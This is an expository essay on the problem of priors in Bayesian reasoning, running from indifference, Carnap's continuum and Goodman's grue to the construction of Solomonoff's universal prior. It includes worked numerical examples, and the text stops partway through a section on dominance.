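# The Problem of Priors in Ideal Inductive Agents

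## The prior in Bayesian reasoning

Bayesian reasoning handles uncertainty by assigning a probability to each hypothesis and revising those probabilities with Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. The prior is the set of probabilities assigned before the evidence arrives. Most Bayesians agree on the rule but not on where the prior should come from, and this open question is the problem of priors. The best-known attempt at a fully general answer is the universal prior, proposed by Ray Solomonoff in 1964, which gives more weight to whatever a short computer program could have produced.

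Research on extrasensory perception (ESP) shows how widely people with different priors can disagree after seeing the same evidence. In a ganzfeld experiment, a "sender" looks at a photograph or short video while a "receiver", in a sound-isolated room with red light in the eyes and white noise in the ears, tries to describe it. The receiver then picks the target from four candidates, so guessing alone would succeed 25 per cent of the time. Utts (2011), in *Are We All Bayesians*, pooled 56 such studies and counted 709 hits in 2,124 sessions (33.4 per cent). She then calculated what people with different priors should conclude from these results.

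Her skeptic starts out 90 per cent sure that the typical study's true hit rate lies between 24.5 and 25.5 per cent, while her believer is equally sure that it lies between 30 and 36. Both update on all 56 studies by the same rule. The skeptic ends with a best estimate of 25.7 per cent and the believer with 32.6, and the ranges that each now considers 95 per cent likely do not overlap. An open-minded observer, who began with a range from 12 to 41 per cent, ends at 33, close to the raw hit rate.

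Nobody in this exercise has miscalculated. Utts, a statistician who has advised parapsychologists since the 1980s and so is a party to the dispute, thinks it helps explain why disbelievers hold out against the data. But a low prior can reflect earlier evidence rather than stubbornness. Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues (2011) give the example of casinos in *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, a reply to a different set of ESP experiments by the psychologist Daryl Bem. Bem had reported that people could anticipate the position of one kind of picture 53.1 per cent of the time. A roulette player who could foresee the winning colour that often, starting with 100 euros and betting 10 at a time, would have a 48.6 per cent chance of reaching a million before going broke. Casinos still make profits, which is evidence against such an ability.

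### Bayes' rule in odds form

A hypothesis, in this setting, is any claim definite enough to give probabilities to what one might observe. The probability that it gives to what one did observe is its likelihood. Multiply each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, rescale so that the results add up to one, and those results are the posterior, the probabilities one should hold after the evidence. With two hypotheses A and B and evidence E, the rescaling cancels out:

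P(A | E) / P(B | E) = P(A) / P(B) × P(E | A) / P(E | B)

In words, the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the ratio of the likelihoods. Statisticians call that ratio the Bayes factor.

Suppose a piece of evidence is ten times likelier under A than under B. Someone who began with odds of 1:100 on A moves to 1:10. Someone who began at 1:1 moves to 10:1. They have learned the same thing and moved by the same factor, and yet one of them still thinks A improbable while the other is fairly confident of it. More evidence of the same strength, if each piece is independent of the rest, carries both of them on:

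| Pieces of evidence | Odds on A, starting at 1:100 | Odds on A, starting at 1:1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:100 (1%) | 1:1 (50%) |
| 1 | 1:10 (9%) | 10:1 (91%) |
| 2 | 1:1 (50%) | 100:1 (99%) |
| 4 | 100:1 (99%) | 10,000:1 (99.99%) |

The odds differ by a factor of 100 in every row. What shrinks is the difference in probability, and by the fourth piece of evidence few decisions would turn on it. Priors wash out like this when evidence keeps coming and the hypotheses disagree about it. (A prior of exactly zero never does, since no factor can lift it.)

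Enough evidence can overcome even an extreme prior. As an illustration, Wagenmakers and colleagues set the prior probability of precognition at 10⁻²⁰ and imagine one flawless experiment whose result is 19 times likelier if precognition exists. The posterior is still only 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁹, but sixteen independent experiments with equally strong results would raise it above one half.

The Bayes factor is less objective than it looks when a hypothesis leaves the size of an effect open, because it then depends on a further prior over the possible sizes. "This coin is biased", for example, gives no definite probability to 60 heads in 100 tosses without a prior over the possible biases. If every chance of heads from 0 to 1 is equally probable, 60 heads are slightly less likely under "biased" than under "fair", by a factor of 0.91. If a biased coin is assumed to have exactly a 60 per cent chance of heads,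 the same result favours "biased" by 7.5 to 1. The two sides in the ESP dispute disagreed about this kind of prior. Wagenmakers and colleagues reanalysed Bem's data and found the evidence for precognition weak to nonexistent. Utts objects that their analysis assumed any effect would be huge, and says that the same data overwhelmingly support precognition under a prior that favours small effects.

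### From hypotheses to the next bit

A prior over hypotheses also implies a forecast. The probability of the next observation is the average of its probabilities under each hypothesis, weighted by the current probabilities of the hypotheses. For example, suppose the probability that the next ball drawn from an urn is white is 0.9 under hypothesis A and 0.1 under hypothesis B. A person with odds of 10:1 on A over B then expects white with probability 0.83, while a person with odds of 1:10 expects it with probability 0.17.

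In *The Problem of Induction*, Henderson works through the more general case, where the urn may hold any proportion of white balls and each ball is put back after it is drawn. If all proportions start out equally probable, then after n white balls in N draws, the probability that the next ball is white is (n + 1)/(N + 2). After 90 white balls in 100 draws, this probability is 91/102, or about 0.89.

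Nearly all prediction problems can be written as strings of bits. Draws from an urn become such a string if white is coded as 1 and black as 0, and the task is then to give a probability to the next bit, given the string so far. Problems with more outcomes take more bits. A weather forecaster can code dry, rain, sleet and snow as 00, 01, 10 and 11. The probability of snow is then the probability that the first bit is 1, times the probability that the second is 1 given that the first was. Most text, images and instrument readings are already stored as bits. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, takes predicting a binary sequence as the basic learning problem, and suggests that it may have a claim to be universal to the extent that other learning problems can be coded into it. A question fits this format only if its answer appears somewhere in the string.

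Comparing forecasters requires a penalty for bad forecasts. The standard penalty for sequences is log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, 1/8 gives 3 bits, and certainty in the right outcome gives zero. If Utts's skeptic and believer forecast one more ganzfeld session, with hit probabilities of 25.7 and 32.6 per cent, a hit gives the skeptic a loss of 1.96 bits and the believer 1.62. A miss gives the skeptic 0.43 bits and the believer 0.57.

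The forecasters therefore learn very little from one session. But losses add up, and a forecaster's total loss over a sequence equals minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to the whole sequence. The gap between two forecasters' totals is therefore the logarithm of a Bayes factor. If a third of all further sessions were hits and neither forecaster changed their forecast, the believer would be about 20 bits ahead after a thousand sessions, which is a Bayes factor of more than a million.

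### The problem of priors

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* identifies two norms that most Bayesians accept. The first is that a person's probabilities at any one time should obey the probability axioms, which require that none is negative, that they sum to one over all the possibilities, and that the probability of a claim is the sum over the possibilities in which it is true. The second is that the person should change these probabilities only by Bayes' rule. One argument for the axioms is that people who break them will accept bets that together are bound to lose money. Someone who is 75 per cent sure of a claim and 30 per cent sure of its negation should be willing to pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. The two tickets cost $105 and exactly one of them pays $100, so the buyer loses $5 whether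 or not the claim is true.

Neither norm settles what to expect after seeing a hundred ravens, all of them black. A person who treats ravens like the urn above, with every proportion of black ones equally probable at the start, will give a probability of 101/102 that the next one is black. Someone else might start by treating every possible sequence of colours as equally probable. This prior seems at least as neutral, but it keeps the probability that the next raven is black at exactly one half, however many black ravens have been seen. A third person could start with odds of 9:1 on "the first hundred will be black and the rest white" against "all will be black", and give no weight to any other hypothesis. The observations had a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, so the Bayes factor is 1, the odds stay at 9:1, and this person gives a probability of 0.9 that the next raven is white.

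All three obey the axioms and update correctly, yet most people would say that at least one of them is unreasonable. The problem of priors is to find what, if anything, justifies that judgment. The axioms and Bayes' rule determine how to update a prior, but not which prior to start from.

David Hume raised much the same difficulty in 1739, without the mathematics. He asked why we expect the next loaf of bread to nourish us because past loaves have. Logic alone cannot justify the expectation, he argued, since a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction, and experience cannot either, since any argument from experience already assumes that the future will resemble the past. Probability theory may not avoid this problem. The urn calculation uses only mathematics to get from past draws to a probability for the next one, but it needs a prior, and Henderson suggests that the empirical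 assumptions may enter there. On that reading, the Bayesian framework shows where the assumption Hume identified enters the reasoning but does not solve his problem.

Many Bayesians accept this. On what Sterkenburg describes as the establishment view, rationality requires coherent probabilities and correct updating but doesn't constrain the prior, so inductive conclusions are justified only relative to the assumptions in the prior. No prior is universal, because its assumptions will suit some circumstances and fail in others. Solomonoff's proposal is interesting largely because its advocates argue that a universal prior exists.

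### Ideal agents, bounded reasoners and hard-to-test questions

The problem is easy to overlook in everyday life because most priors, like the skeptic's view of ESP, are posteriors from earlier evidence. But the chain must start with some probabilities that no evidence has shaped. The ideal inductive agent is an imagined reasoner whose starting point is explicit. Before observing anything, it has a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every hypothesis it can entertain. It has unlimited computing power and learns only by Bayes' rule. Its prior and its observations therefore determine everything it will ever believe, so only evidence can correct a bad prior.

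People and actual machines are bounded reasoners, with limited time, memory and hypotheses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two norms would require them to have probabilities precise to potentially infinitely many digits, to fit all of those probabilities together perfectly, and to be certain of every logical truth. Bounded reasoners can also change their minds by working out what a theory implies, without observing anything new. The encyclopedia gives the example of Einstein, who worked out in 1915 that his new theory of general relativity implied an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. His confidence in the theory rightly increased. An ideal agent could not have had that experience, because it would have had the theory among its hypotheses from the beginning, known at once what the theory implied, and counted Mercury's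 orbit in its favor as soon as the astronomical data came in.

For either sort of reasoner, the prior matters most on questions that are hard to test, either because the rival answers predict nearly the same available evidence or because the answer comes to light once, late or never. More sessions would measure the ganzfeld hit rate more precisely, but it is much harder to tell whether a high rate comes from ESP or from some unnoticed leak of ordinary information. Both explanations predict extra hits, so another thousand sessions of the same design could leave the odds between them nearly unchanged.

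Some questions will be answered only after decades. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had two groups of eleven people debate whether artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, an exercise it describes in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the probability at 20 per cent. The skeptical group, mainly "superforecasters" with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, put it at 0.12 per cent. These probabilities correspond to odds of 1:4 and roughly 1:830, so the skeptics would need evidence with a Bayes factor of about 200 to reach the concerned group's estimate. The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, and the two groups may well have interpreted the existing evidence differently as well as starting from different priors, so the gap does not measure the difference in priors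 alone. If no catastrophe occurs, that cannot be confirmed before 2100, and until then both sides have only indirect evidence.

An event that occurs only once raises a different difficulty. Suppose one forecaster gives a candidate a 90 per cent chance of winning an election and another gives 60 per cent. If the candidate wins, the Bayes factor between the two forecasts is only 1.5, which is very weak evidence, and nobody can run the election again. Pooling it with other elections gives a longer record, but this requires assuming that the others are relevantly similar, and that judgment depends partly on one's prior.

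Observation can never settle some questions. The standard philosophical example is skepticism about the external world. If the hypothesis of a perfect illusion predicts every experience that a real world would produce, the Bayes factor between the two hypotheses is 1 however much evidence comes in, so an ideal agent's odds always equal its prior odds.

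## Priors from symmetry, from logic and from personal opinion

The oldest rule for choosing a prior is to give equal probabilities to possibilities when one has no reason to think any of them more likely than another. John Maynard Keynes named it the principle of indifference in 1921, although Pierre-Simon Laplace had relied on it a century earlier. If one knows only that a die has six similar faces, one should assign each face a probability of 1/6. The earlier urn calculation used this principle to derive Laplace's rule of succession, which says that an event that has occurred in s of n trials has a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) of occurring in the next.

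Laplace's rule gives a probability even to events that have never happened. Suppose an event has not occurred in 70 years of records, and each year is a trial with the same unknown chance. The probability that it occurs next year is 1/72, so the probability that it does not is 71/72. If it does not occur that year, the probability that it also does not occur the year after is 72/73, and so on up to 170/171 for the hundredth year. The probability of a hundred years without the event is the product 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 170/171. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves 71/171, or 0.415. The chance that the event occurs at least once in the century is therefore about 58 per cent.

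In 1946 the statistician Harold Jeffreys published another recipe for priors, which here gives the rule (s + 1/2)/(n + 1). The probability for next year falls to 0.5/71. The probability of a quiet century becomes 70.5/71 × 71.5/72 × … × 169.5/170, which is 0.642, or about the square root of 70/170. The chance that the event occurs during the century is therefore about 36 per cent.

Both rules follow from one fact about averages. If the probability density of an unknown chance θ is proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1), then the average of θ is a/(a + b). Observing s events in n trials multiplies the prior by θ^s × (1 − θ)^(n−s). Laplace's prior is flat, so after the observations a = s + 1 and b = n − s + 1, and the average is (s + 1)/(n + 2). Jeffreys's prior is proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), so a = s + 1/2 and b = n − s + 1/2, and the average is (s + 1/2)/(n + 1).

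Jeffreys's prior is higher than Laplace's near 0 and 1. It gives a probability of 6.4 per cent to the event's yearly chance being below 1 in 100, where Laplace's gives 1 per cent, and 70 years without the event favour those small values. For common events the choice of prior hardly matters. After 30 occurrences in 100 trials, Laplace's rule puts the chance of an occurrence on the next trial at 30.4 per cent and Jeffreys's puts it at 30.2 per cent. The rules disagree most about rare events, for which records provide the least evidence.

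### The cube factory

Laplace's rule depends on treating all values of θ as equally probable, but one could as easily treat all values of √θ that way. Bas van Fraassen's cube factory, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, illustrates the problem. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If all lengths are equally probable, the probability that the next cube has a side of at most half a foot is 1/2. But such a cube also has faces of at most a quarter of a square foot and a volume of at most an eighth of a cubic foot. If all areas are equally probable, the answer is 1/4, and if all volumes are, it is 1/8. Length, area and volume are three ways to describe the same event, and someone who knows only the maximum size seems to have no reason to prefer any of them.

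Keynes knew of simpler cases, such as a reader who doesn't know the colour of a book's cover. The reader might give probability 1/2 each to "red" and "not red", then do the same for green and for blue. The probabilities of the three colours would then add up to more than one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction*, Keynes's remedy was to apply the principle only to a finite list of alternatives that do not divide into further alternatives of the same kind. This solves the problem with the book, since "not red" divides into other colours, but it doesn't help with the cubes, because every range of lengths contains shorter ranges.

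Jeffreys designed his recipe to give the same answer under every description. The prior density is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how easily a trial can distinguish neighbouring values of θ. For a coin, the Fisher information is 1/(θ(1 − θ)). It takes far fewer tosses to tell a 1 per cent chance of heads from a 2 per cent chance than to tell 50 from 51, so a range near zero gets more probability than an equally long range in the middle. Two coins are equally hard to tell apart whether one writes θ or √θ, so people who start from either description arrive at the same prior, provided they have the same experiment in mind. Someone who planned to watch for 70 years and someone who planned to watch until the event first occurred would get different priors, and could draw different conclusions from the same 70 years without the event.

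The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed a more general condition: people should assign the same probabilities in any two problems about which they know the same things. For a square whose side is between 1 and 4 centimetres, the probability that the side is at most 2 is 1/3 if all lengths are equally probable and 1/5 if all areas are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jaynes's approach gives 1/2. If one's knowledge favours no particular unit of length, changing the unit should not change the prior, so the range from 1 to 2 must be as probable as the range from 2 to 4, since each is a doubling. Areas give the same result, because the ranges from 1 to 4 and from 4 to 16 are both fourfold increases.

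The same reasoning fails in the cube factory, where sides can be arbitrarily short. The side should be equally likely to fall in each of the ranges from 1 to 1/2, from 1/2 to 1/4, from 1/4 to 1/8 and so on, but infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to one. Setting a minimum size avoids this problem, but the answer then depends largely on the minimum. The probability that the side is at most half the maximum is 85 per cent if the shortest possible side is one hundredth of the longest, 90 per cent if it is one thousandth and 95 per cent if it is one millionth.

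Jaynes also extended indifference to cases where one knows something, through the principle of maximum entropy. Entropy here is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is largest when the probabilities are most evenly spread. The principle is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what one knows. If one knows nothing about a die, this gives each face a probability of 1/6. If one knows only that its average roll is 4.5 instead of 3.5, the probabilities rise by a factor of about 1.45 from each face to the next, from 5 per cent for a one to 35 per cent for a six. The principle works well for a finite list of outcomes and a definite constraint. For an infinite list, no even distribution exists, so background knowledge has to supply a further constraint, and there is no general theory for choosing it. For continuous quantities such as length, the result again depends on how the quantity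 is described, which is why Jaynes also needed the invariance condition.

In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, Hutter (2007) uses the limits of these methods to argue for Solomonoff's prior. He grants that they give good priors for many small problems. But a problem may have no obvious symmetry, and he finds that the classical principles typically break down or do not apply for the very large classes of hypotheses that a general theory of prediction needs.

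Physics gives a reason to doubt that reflection alone can find the right symmetry. If two particles are placed in two equally available states, the probability that both are in the same state depends on which arrangements are treated as equally likely. Counting which particle is where gives four arrangements and a probability of 1/2. Counting only how many particles are in each state gives three arrangements and a probability of 2/3. If two particles can never share a state, the probability is 0. Physicists had to learn from experiments that photons follow the second count, electrons follow the third, and no known particles follow the first, which might have seemed the most natural.

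Defenders of indifference can reply that the principle itself is sound. Roger White argued in 2010 that a paradox like the cube factory needs two judgements, that one has no reason to favour any length over another and that one has no reason to favour any volume, and that these already conflict before any probabilities come in. At least one must be mistaken. *Impermissive Bayesianism*, by Christopher Meacham, disputes this defence. Even if White is right, someone still has to say which judgement is the mistaken one, and Schwarz, in *Simplicity and indifference*, calls a closely related question, which similarities between propositions should count, the tricky part. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, draws the opposite lesson. Someone completely ignorant of an outcome is just as ignorant of each of its parts, he argues, and no probability distribution can represent that, because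 it must divide the probability of the whole among the parts. (Some Bayesians would use a range of probabilities instead.)

### Carnap's continuum and Goodman's "grue"

Rudolf Carnap hoped to find priors in logic. In his *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he set up simple artificial languages, with names for individuals and predicates for their properties, and assigned a probability to every complete description of a world in each language. Treating all the descriptions as equally probable would rule out learning from experience, as it did with the ravens. Carnap therefore divided the probability equally among the possible numbers of black ravens, then divided each number's share equally among the descriptions with that number. With three ravens, "all black" gets 1/4, and each of the three descriptions with exactly two black ravens gets 1/12. Observing one black raven then raises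 the probability that the next is black from 1/2 to 2/3. In general, this method yields Laplace's rule.

Carnap soon recognised that his method was one of infinitely many. Suppose things come in k kinds, and nᵢ of the n things observed so far belong to kind i. In the continuum of methods that he published in 1952, the probability that the next thing is of kind i is

(nᵢ + λ/k) / (n + λ)

where λ can be any number from zero upwards. One can think of λ as a number of imaginary earlier observations, shared equally among the kinds. The larger it is, the more real observations it takes to move the forecast. With two kinds, λ = 2 is Laplace's rule and λ = 1 is Jeffreys's.

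| λ (two kinds) | Next raven is black, after 100 black ones | Event occurs within 100 years, after 70 without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 (Jeffreys) | 99.5% | 36% |
| 2 (Laplace) | 99.0% | 58% |
| 10 | 95.5% | 98% |
| infinite | 50% | almost 100% |

Carnap rejected λ = 0 because it would make someone certain that all ravens are black after seeing one black raven. Logic does not determine which of the other values to use. Carnap came to regard the choice as practical, and wrote that a scientist might change inductive methods as he changes a saw or an automobile. This view gives up the hope that logic alone determines how strongly evidence supports a conclusion. If scientists choose λ by how well each value has worked, they need some other inductive method to judge that record.

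The formula also has the awkward consequence that, with any positive λ, no finite number of observations can give a universal law of nature about infinitely many things a probability above zero. Under Laplace's rule, someone who has seen 100 ravens, all black, gives a probability of 101/201, about 50 per cent, to the next 100 all being black. The probability falls to about 1 per cent for the next 10,000 and to zero for an endless series.

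Nelson Goodman's objection concerned the choice of language, and it would remain even if everyone agreed on λ. Choose some future date, and call a thing "grue" if someone examines it before that date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Suppose people have examined 100 emeralds so far and all were green, which means all were also grue. If "green" is the basic predicate, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 101/102 that the first emerald examined after the date will be green. If "grue" is the basic predicate, the rule gives the same probability that it will be grue, and therefore blue.

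Carnap wanted to restrict his method to purely qualitative predicates, which would exclude "grue" as artificial because its definition mentions a date. Goodman answered that whether a predicate is purely qualitative depends on the language one starts from. Let "bleen" apply to things examined before the date that are blue, and to all other things that are green. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen", and would think "green" was the predicate that mentioned a date. Goodman's own solution was to prefer predicates that people have often used in successful predictions. This may well be good advice, but it relies on the history of a language rather than its logic. Imre Lakatos added that scientific progress often changes the vocabulary of a science, and that each change would alter Carnap's probabilities.

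### Coherence as the only rule

Frank Ramsey had rejected the idea of a logical prior long before Carnap's attempt. Keynes believed that people can directly see how strongly a piece of evidence supports a conclusion. Ramsey replied in 1926 that he did not perceive any such relations and would have to be persuaded by argument that they exist. Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and later Leonard Savage developed subjective Bayesianism, which treats a prior as a person's own opinion and requires only that it be coherent. De Finetti held that a probability "is not susceptible of being proved or disproved by the facts", because it measures someone's belief.

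The failures of the other methods are a large part of the case for subjectivism. Each method depended on a choice that looked purely formal but contained an assumption about the world, such as the choice between length and volume, the value of λ or the list of basic predicates. Subjectivists state the assumption openly in the prior. The philosopher Colin Howson compares their theory to deductive logic, which determines what follows from a set of premises without supplying the premises. People who start from different premises can reach different conclusions without that being a failure of logic.

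De Finetti also considered someone who thinks that the order in which black and white ravens turn up carries no information, so that any two sequences of the same length with the same number of black ravens are equally probable, however long they are. He proved that this person must make forecasts exactly as if ravens had a fixed but unknown chance of being black and she had a prior over that chance. She will learn from experience unless that prior puts all its weight on a single value. The person who treated all sequences as equally probable puts all the weight on a chance of one half, and the person who expected a hundred black ravens and then white ones thinks that the order matters. The theorem therefore reduces a large part of inductive reasoning to one judgement about order, but it doesn't show whether that judgement is correct.

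Critics say that this view permits almost any prior, since the person who expects white ravens next is as coherent as anyone. Subjectivists often answer that evidence will bring people's opinions closer. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if two people agree about which events have zero probability, each must be certain that their forecasts will converge as they share more and more evidence. But the theorem concerns what the two people expect, and it puts no limit on how long convergence takes. Utts's skeptic and believer, for example, still disagreed widely after more than 2,000 ganzfeld sessions.

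Some Bayesians therefore also require that, where possible, the probability of the true hypothesis should eventually become high and stay high if evidence keeps accumulating. This excludes a prior that stays at one half for ever. It still allows one that favours a change to white after a hundred ravens, or after a million, because the next raven would show whether the change had happened. Beddor (2026), in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, looks for a solution in reliabilism, roughly the view that a belief is justified if the process behind it tends to produce true beliefs. By such a standard, the prior that expects white ravens could be unjustified, though the person who has it might be unable to tell.

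Even the subjectivists' more modest claim, that induction is justified relative to the assumptions in a prior, is disputed. Sterkenburg cites de Canson (2025), who questions whether the idea goes back to the people usually credited with it and whether it succeeds.

### One rational opinion or several

White defends the uniqueness thesis, according to which any body of evidence makes exactly one attitude to a given claim rational. On this view, if two people have the same evidence and reach different conclusions, at least one of them is irrational. Permissivists think that evidence sometimes permits more than one rational attitude. Because the thesis covers every case, one counterexample would refute it, and *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* describes the search for one as a common permissivist strategy.

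In his best-known argument, from 2005, White asks what a permissivist could hope to gain by examining evidence. Suppose a juror knows that the evidence in a trial would make it rational to believe the defendant guilty and equally rational to believe him innocent. She could study the evidence or take a pill that gives her one of the two beliefs at random. Either way, her evidence permits the belief she ends up with. If studying the evidence can rationally lead to either verdict, White sees no reason to think it will lead her to the truth more often than the pill would. A person who admits that the opposite opinion would be just as rational therefore seems to have no good reason to keep her own.

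Miriam Schoenfield replied in 2014 that people assess evidence by different standards and that each person has reason to trust her own. By the juror's standards, weighing the evidence is more likely to lead to the truth than taking a pill. The juror can accept that someone with other standards would be rational to reach the opposite verdict and still think those standards are less reliable.

A Bayesian's prior encodes her standards, and log loss makes Schoenfield's point exact, because each person's own forecast has the lowest expected loss by her own probabilities. Utts's skeptic and believer each expect to do better than the other by about 0.02 bits per session, so neither has any reason to think that a random choice between the two forecasts would do as well as her own.

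This answers White's charge that a permissivist's opinions must be arbitrary from her own point of view. But any coherent person could give the same answer, including one who expects the next raven to be white, since he too expects his own forecasts to do best. Titelbaum and Kopec insist that permissivism does not imply that anything goes, and a permissivist can say that some standards are irrational, but she then needs an account of which standards those are, and coherence alone doesn't provide one.

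Reasonable people may disagree because they have different attitudes to risk, and Richard Pettigrew uses this to argue for permissivism in *Epistemic risk and permissive rationality (part I)* (2020). Under log loss, for example, a forecaster with no evidence about a yes-or-no question can choose a probability of one half and be sure of losing 1 bit. A forecast of 0.9 would lose only 0.15 bits if the answer is yes, but 3.3 bits if it is no. A cautious person might insist on one half while a bolder one accepts the gamble, and it is hard to show that either attitude is irrational.

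White's thesis could be true even if nobody can say which opinion is the rational one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of whether there is a single rational opinion from the question of which rules a prior should obey. It notes that Carnap and Jaynes, who proposed such rules, were not committed to uniqueness. Someone who accepts the thesis still has to choose between 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 in the cube factory example.

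## How the universal prior is built and what it guarantees

The universal prior depends on a choice of programming language, whereas Carnap's priors depended on a choice of basic predicates. It gives any data the probability that a computer would output them if it ran random bits as a program in that language. A run of a million 0s is far more likely to come from this computer than from a million tosses of a coin, because a few short programs print it.

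*A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) describes four models of induction, one of which bases priors on the length of the programs that print the data. Solomonoff thought the models were probably equivalent, but he presented few rigorous results. Leonid Levin supplied the missing mathematics in the early 1970s, and Solomonoff proved his main theorem about prediction in 1978.

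### From random bits to a forecast

The computer must be a universal machine, which can run every program. It reads its input one bit at a time and prints its output one bit at a time, and it can never take back a bit it has printed. It need not ever stop, since data such as weather records have no last entry. If a coin decides each bit of the input, the chance of getting a particular program of L bits is 2^(−L), which is 1/8 for a program of 3 bits and 1/1,024 for one of 10 bits. The universal prior of a string x adds up these chances:

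M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x

A program is minimal for x if the machine has printed all of x by the time it has read the program's last bit, but not before. Without this condition, the sum would count the same program many times, because adding useless bits to the end of a program that prints x gives another input that prints x.

To forecast the next bit, one divides one such sum by another. The probability that a 1 follows x is

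M(1 | x) = M(x1) / M(x)

where x1 is x with a 1 added at the end. In other words, of all the random inputs that would have printed the data so far, it is the share that would go on to print a 1. Each new bit eliminates the programs that would have printed the other one, and the survivors keep their relative weights.

The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare a number made of a thousand 9s with a thousand random digits. A short program can print the first by repeating a digit. The shortest program for the second will usually contain the digits themselves, which take about 3,300 bits. Most strings are like the second, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length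 has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so the shortest programs tend to contribute most to M(x). *Algorithmic probability* (Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi, 2007) states that −log₂ M(x) differs from K(x) by at most a term logarithmic in the length of x. The universal prior M(x) is therefore roughly 2^(−K(x)).

### A machine with two programs

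Suppose that only two programs on some machine print anything. "Print 0 for ever" takes 3 bits and has a weight of 1/8, or 128/1,024. "Print ten 0s, then 1s for ever" takes 10 bits and has a weight of 1/1,024. If the first ten bits are all 0s, both programs fit the data, which therefore have a probability of 129/1,024. Only the second program goes on to print a 1, so the probability that the next bit is a 1 is

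(1/1,024) / (129/1,024) = 1/129

or about 0.8 per cent. If the eleventh bit is a 0, the second program drops out and the probability of a 1 falls to zero for good. If it is a 1, the first program drops out and the forecast is 1s from then on.

The toy shows what the universal prior can do about the person who expected a hundred black ravens and then white ones. The first ten bits cannot distinguish the two programs. The odds of 128:1 come entirely from the prior, because the second program needs 7 extra bits to specify the change. (On a different universal machine, the second program could be the shorter one.)

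A real universal machine has infinitely many other programs. Some print endless 0s in a more roundabout way. Others switch to 1s after eleven 0s or after a million, so the predicted probability of a 1 never falls to zero. No program can compute the full sum exactly.

The toy example also leaves out programs that use their input as a source of randomness. Suppose a 4-bit instruction makes the machine copy the rest of its input to its output. The copied bits are random, so the instruction amounts to the hypothesis that the data are fair coin tosses. It adds 2^(−4) × 2^(−10) to the probability of ten 0s, which hardly changes the forecast for the next bit. The chance of a 1 is now 33/4,130, still about 0.8 per cent. But if the data begin 0110, only the copying instruction fits them, and the chance of a 1 is one half for every later bit. Another program could read the input two bits at a time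 and print a 0 only when both are 0, so that it prints 1s 75 per cent of the time. In this way, deterministic programs can represent probabilistic hypotheses.

### Missing probability

Some programs print a few bits and then run for ever without printing another. Suppose the two-program machine also has a 5-bit program that does this after printing ten 0s. Its weight is 32/1,024, which raises the probability of ten 0s to 161/1,024. The probability of eleven 0s is still 128/1,024, and the probability of ten 0s followed by a 1 is still 1/1,024. After ten 0s, the probability that the next bit is a 0 is therefore 79.5 per cent, and the probability that it is a 1 is 0.6 per cent. The remaining 19.9 per cent is the probability that no further bit comes.

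A function that can lose probability like this is called a semimeasure. It satisfies M(x0) + M(x1) ≤ M(x), whereas an ordinary probability distribution, or measure, requires equality. One cannot delete the programs that get stuck, because no general method can distinguish them from programs that are merely slow.

Solomonoff's solution, called normalization, rescales the two forecasts so that they add up to one:

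M_norm(1 | x) = M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1))

In the example, this brings the chance of a 1 back to 1/129. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that normalization never lowers the probability of any string, so the normalized version keeps the guarantees described below. But normalization makes the prior harder to approximate.

### A mixture of all semi-computable hypotheses

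The universal prior has a second form, which looks more like the priors of the earlier sections. A universal machine can imitate any other machine once it has read a code that identifies that machine. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) writes this as U(i′q) = Tᵢ(q), which means that if the universal machine U reads the code i′ and then the input q, it prints whatever machine number i would print on q.

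Now group the random inputs by the code they begin with. A fraction 2^(−length(i′)) of them begin with i′, and the bits after the code are still random, so they drive machine i just as a coin would. Let νᵢ(x) be the probability that machine i, fed random bits, prints an output that begins with x. Then

M(x) = Σ wᵢ νᵢ(x), with wᵢ = 2^(−length(i′))

This is an ordinary Bayesian average, in which each νᵢ is a hypothesis and wᵢ is its prior.

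The hypotheses in the sum are all the semi-computable semimeasures. A function is semi-computable if some program can compute rising estimates that converge to its value, even if we may never know how close they are. M is itself semi-computable, because we can estimate M(x) by running all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and adding a program's weight when its output begins with x. The estimate never falls, but we may not know how close it is to M(x) because slow programs may still add to it.

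The usual weight for a hypothesis ν is 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that computes ν or, if ν is only semi-computable, approximates it from below. Sterkenburg presents a theorem that the priors one can get by feeding coin tosses to universal machines are exactly the mixtures with computable weights.

### Dominance and regret

No term in the mixture is negative, so the whole sum is at least as large as any one of its terms:

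M(x) ≥ wᵢ νᵢ(x), for every string x

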